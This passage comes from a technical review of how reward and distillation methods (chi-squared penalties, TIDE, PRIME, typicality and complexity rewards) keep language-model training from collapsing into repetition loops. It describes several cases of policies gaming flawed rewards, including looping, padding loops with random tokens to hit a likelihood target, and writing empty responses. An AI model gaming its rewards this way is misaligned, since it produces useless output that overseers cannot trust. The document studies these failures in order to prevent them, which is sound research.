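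for $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This tail is light, and raw log-likelihood can't exceed zero at all. A KL penalty towards the same reference model therefore can't fail in this particular way with either reward. The argument does not cover self-certainty, which has no ceiling.

Besides light tails, Kwa and colleagues' guarantee requires the reward's errors to be independent of quality, a condition they expect real reward models to violate. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for middling responses, so the highest rewards go to middling responses. Repetition loops could cause the same problem if a reward systematically overrates them. In the earlier example where a reward scored every loop 1.0 too high, loops grew from 0.1% of responses to about 96% despite the KL penalty.

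### A stricter penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence as well:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-1\right)^2$$

The added penalty squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards span a range $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the added penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the limit from about 22,000 to 11. In the loop example, loops would make up 0.9% of responses.

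The choice also has a statistical justification. A reward model learned from the reference model's responses is accurate on those responses. Huang and colleagues prove that its average error on another policy's responses grows at most with the square root of $1 + D_{\chi^2}$. The penalty therefore rises where the reward becomes less trustworthy.

In preference training, the method changes one line of DPO. The implicit reward becomes

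$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The extra term helps keep probability from going to unseen responses. DPO gives the same loss of 0.49 to policy A, which usually writes the preferred response, and policy B, which writes an unseen one 96% of the time. With the new reward, A's loss is 0.41 and B's remains 0.49, because making the preferred response more probable now lowers the loss by itself.

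Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
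| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. The method's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, though it too got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and win rates don't show whether DPO's failures were loops. The limit on how far a response's probability can rise also applies to good responses. With β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a million could reach only about one in 90,000.

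### Bounding the score

In distillation, a few tokens with extremely negative log-ratios can dominate an update. TIDE, the method proposed in *Mismatch Matters*, replaces a negative log-ratio $a$ with

$$h(a) = 2\,[\exp(a/2) - 1]$$

Small penalties hardly change, since $h(-0.1)$ is about −0.098. At $a = -10$ the result is about −1.99, and no penalty can go below −2. Clipping would also set a limit, but when this formula is applied to every sampled token, its update follows the gradient of the squared Hellinger distance, a proper measure of distance between the two models.

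TIDE applies the formula only to the 20% of positions with the most negative log-ratios. It also trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at the 20% of positions where the student most underweights them. The student would take too long to sample those tokens on its own, because their median probability under the student was about 0.0002.

With Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy on nine benchmarks was 6.87% after ordinary distillation and 20.20% with TIDE. Responses averaged 22,395 tokens after ordinary distillation and 7,294 with TIDE. The paper also tested TIDE's parts separately, and gives a slightly different figure for the full method in those results.

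| Training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 6.87% | 22,400 |
| Most negative positions only | 14.58% | 29,700 |
| Most negative positions, bounded | 18.57% | 23,600 |
| Teacher's preferred tokens only | 18.32% | 13,900 |
| Full method | 20.34% | 7,300 |

Bounding added 4 points of accuracy to the selected positions but left responses longer than under ordinary distillation. This is expected from the formula. Bounding changes almost nothing inside a loop, where the log-ratio is already near zero, and it cuts a 10-nat penalty for entering the loop to less than 2.

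Training on the teacher's tokens shortened responses far more. One reason may be that those tokens include the teacher's end-of-response token, which a student of this kind almost never sampled in Yang and colleagues' experiments. *Mismatch Matters* did not test this explanation. TIDE raised accuracy by just one point for the closely matched pair of models that distilled well without it.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the teacher's preferred tokens, but only where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The aim was to preserve variety, because ordinary distillation had left the student uncertain at 6.8% of tokens, versus 18.5% for the teacher. Accuracy rose by 0.99 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The method is unlikely to break a loop, because the teacher becomes more certain as the loop continues, which switches off the extra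 term.

### Updating the scorer with checked answers

An implicit reward can also be trained on right and wrong answers instead of human preferences. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains the log-ratio of a whole response to predict whether the outcome is good. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token's term can score that step without step labels.

PRIME, the method of *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), keeps training this scorer while the policy learns. The page for the resulting model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, describes the cycle. The policy and the scorer start as copies of one fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes responses, the scorer and an answer checker score them, and the scorer trains on those responses using the checker's results. The policy then trains on the two rewards combined.

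This supplies labels for the text that the policy has begun to write. In an earlier example, a loop had a log-ratio of 19.8 nats and a good answer had 15. With β = 0.05, the loop's reward is 0.99, which corresponds to a 73% predicted chance of being correct. If the policy starts producing such loops and the checker marks them wrong, the next update lowers their reward, whereas a fixed scorer would keep overrating them.

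PRIME improved on its fine-tuned starting model by an average of 15.1% across reasoning benchmarks. That gain includes the benefit of reinforcement learning with checked answers, so it does not show how much updating the scorer contributed. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of updating more directly by comparing a frozen self-certainty scorer with a changing one. The changing scorer did better, but neither scorer learned from checked answers.

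The approach also inherits the checker's mistakes. In Cui and colleagues' distillation runs, a response could give the right answer, loop until the length limit and still count as correct. Training the scorer on such verdicts would teach it to favour looping. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also points out that PRIME works only where outcomes are simply right or wrong. That paper's scorer instead learns from comparisons between two complete attempts at a task.

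In distillation, checked answers can also be used to decide when to ignore the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) weights a teacher's token by how much it improves the student's chance of success, estimated from the student's ordinary rollouts. It caps the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's at 4 so that rare tokens can't dominate. When a response does worse than the student's other attempts, training makes its tokens less probable, especially those the teacher also favoured. A loop that ends in failure would therefore become less probable even though the teacher agrees with every token. The method beat the other training methods by 2.4 points on AIME 2024, but the main results measure accuracy, not repetition.

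### Typicality and complexity as rewards

Image researchers got better at detecting images unlike the training data by checking whether an image's likelihood was typical, or by subtracting the image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. Some related methods exist, but there appears to be no published test of either correction as a training reward for text, though one may exist under another name.

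*Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) uses typicality to choose tokens during generation. A token's deviation from typical is

$$D(y_t) = \big|-\log p(y_t) - H(p)\big|$$

where $p$ is the next-token distribution. As a reward, a low $D$ would not discourage loops. Suppose a loop's next token has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has 0.01. The entropy is 0.056 nats and the deviation 0.046. At an ordinary choice between tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the most probable one deviates by 0.35. The loop looks more typical because the model expects it to be predictable.

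Averaging a likelihood reward over a long response doesn't help keep it usable. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) draws on a theorem that, as a model generates longer text, the text's average negative log-probability approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions it was sampled from. The theorem applies to any long text the model samples, including text that repeats in a loop.

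A fixed target, like the one Nalisnick and colleagues took from training data, would do better at first. If good answers average 0.5 nats per token, a repetitive loop averaging 0.04 is easy to spot. But a policy could learn to hit the target with nonsense. For example, inserting one random token at 12 nats after every 23 loop tokens at 0.01 nats brings the average to 0.51.

The closest thing to a complexity reward is *ENTRA* (2026), which aims to make reasoning less redundant. It removes the $k$ most important tokens from the text $T$, measures the entropy $H$ of the remaining tokens' frequencies, and gives a reward of

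$$r = \frac{H}{\log(|T|-k)}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tokens. If 2,000 tokens remain and they consist of ten different tokens repeated 200 times, the reward is $\log 10/\log 2000$, or 0.30. If no token repeats, it is 1. The formula penalises loops but ignores word order, so shuffling a good answer leaves its reward unchanged and a list of unrelated words can get full marks. Such a term needs another reward that measures whether the answer is any good.

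### Cheap warning signs

Truncation and compressibility take very little compute to measure, since they require only the text and a standard compression program. Changes in these measures matter more than their levels. In Luo and colleagues' runs, many responses reached the length limit even while training was healthy, and a sudden jump in truncation was the sign of trouble.

These measures miss collapses toward very short output. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models cut their reasoning to nine tokens or fewer, which leaves nothing to truncate or compress. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained only on the scores of a supervised step-by-step reward model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. Changing the labels used to train the reward model eliminated those responses, but the policy then put its whole solution into one long step. The paper tracks response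 length and KL divergence from the reference model. A sudden fall in length is as suspicious as a rise.

Another test is whether accuracy rises with the reward, as it should if the reward is sound. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tracks both while training a small Qwen model on scores from two process reward models. He et al. saw reward and accuracy diverge when the rewards came from majority voting. This check needs some problems with known answers, even if the training uses none.

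Monitoring accuracy alone can also miss a problem. When *Mismatch Matters* gave the teacher's preferred tokens a quarter of their usual weight, TIDE's accuracy fell only from 20.34% to 20.09%. But average length rose from 7,300 to 26,900 tokens, and the number of responses with format errors rose from 706 to 5,510. The share of distinct four-token sequences, another easily computed measure of repetition, fell from 0.305 to 0.145.
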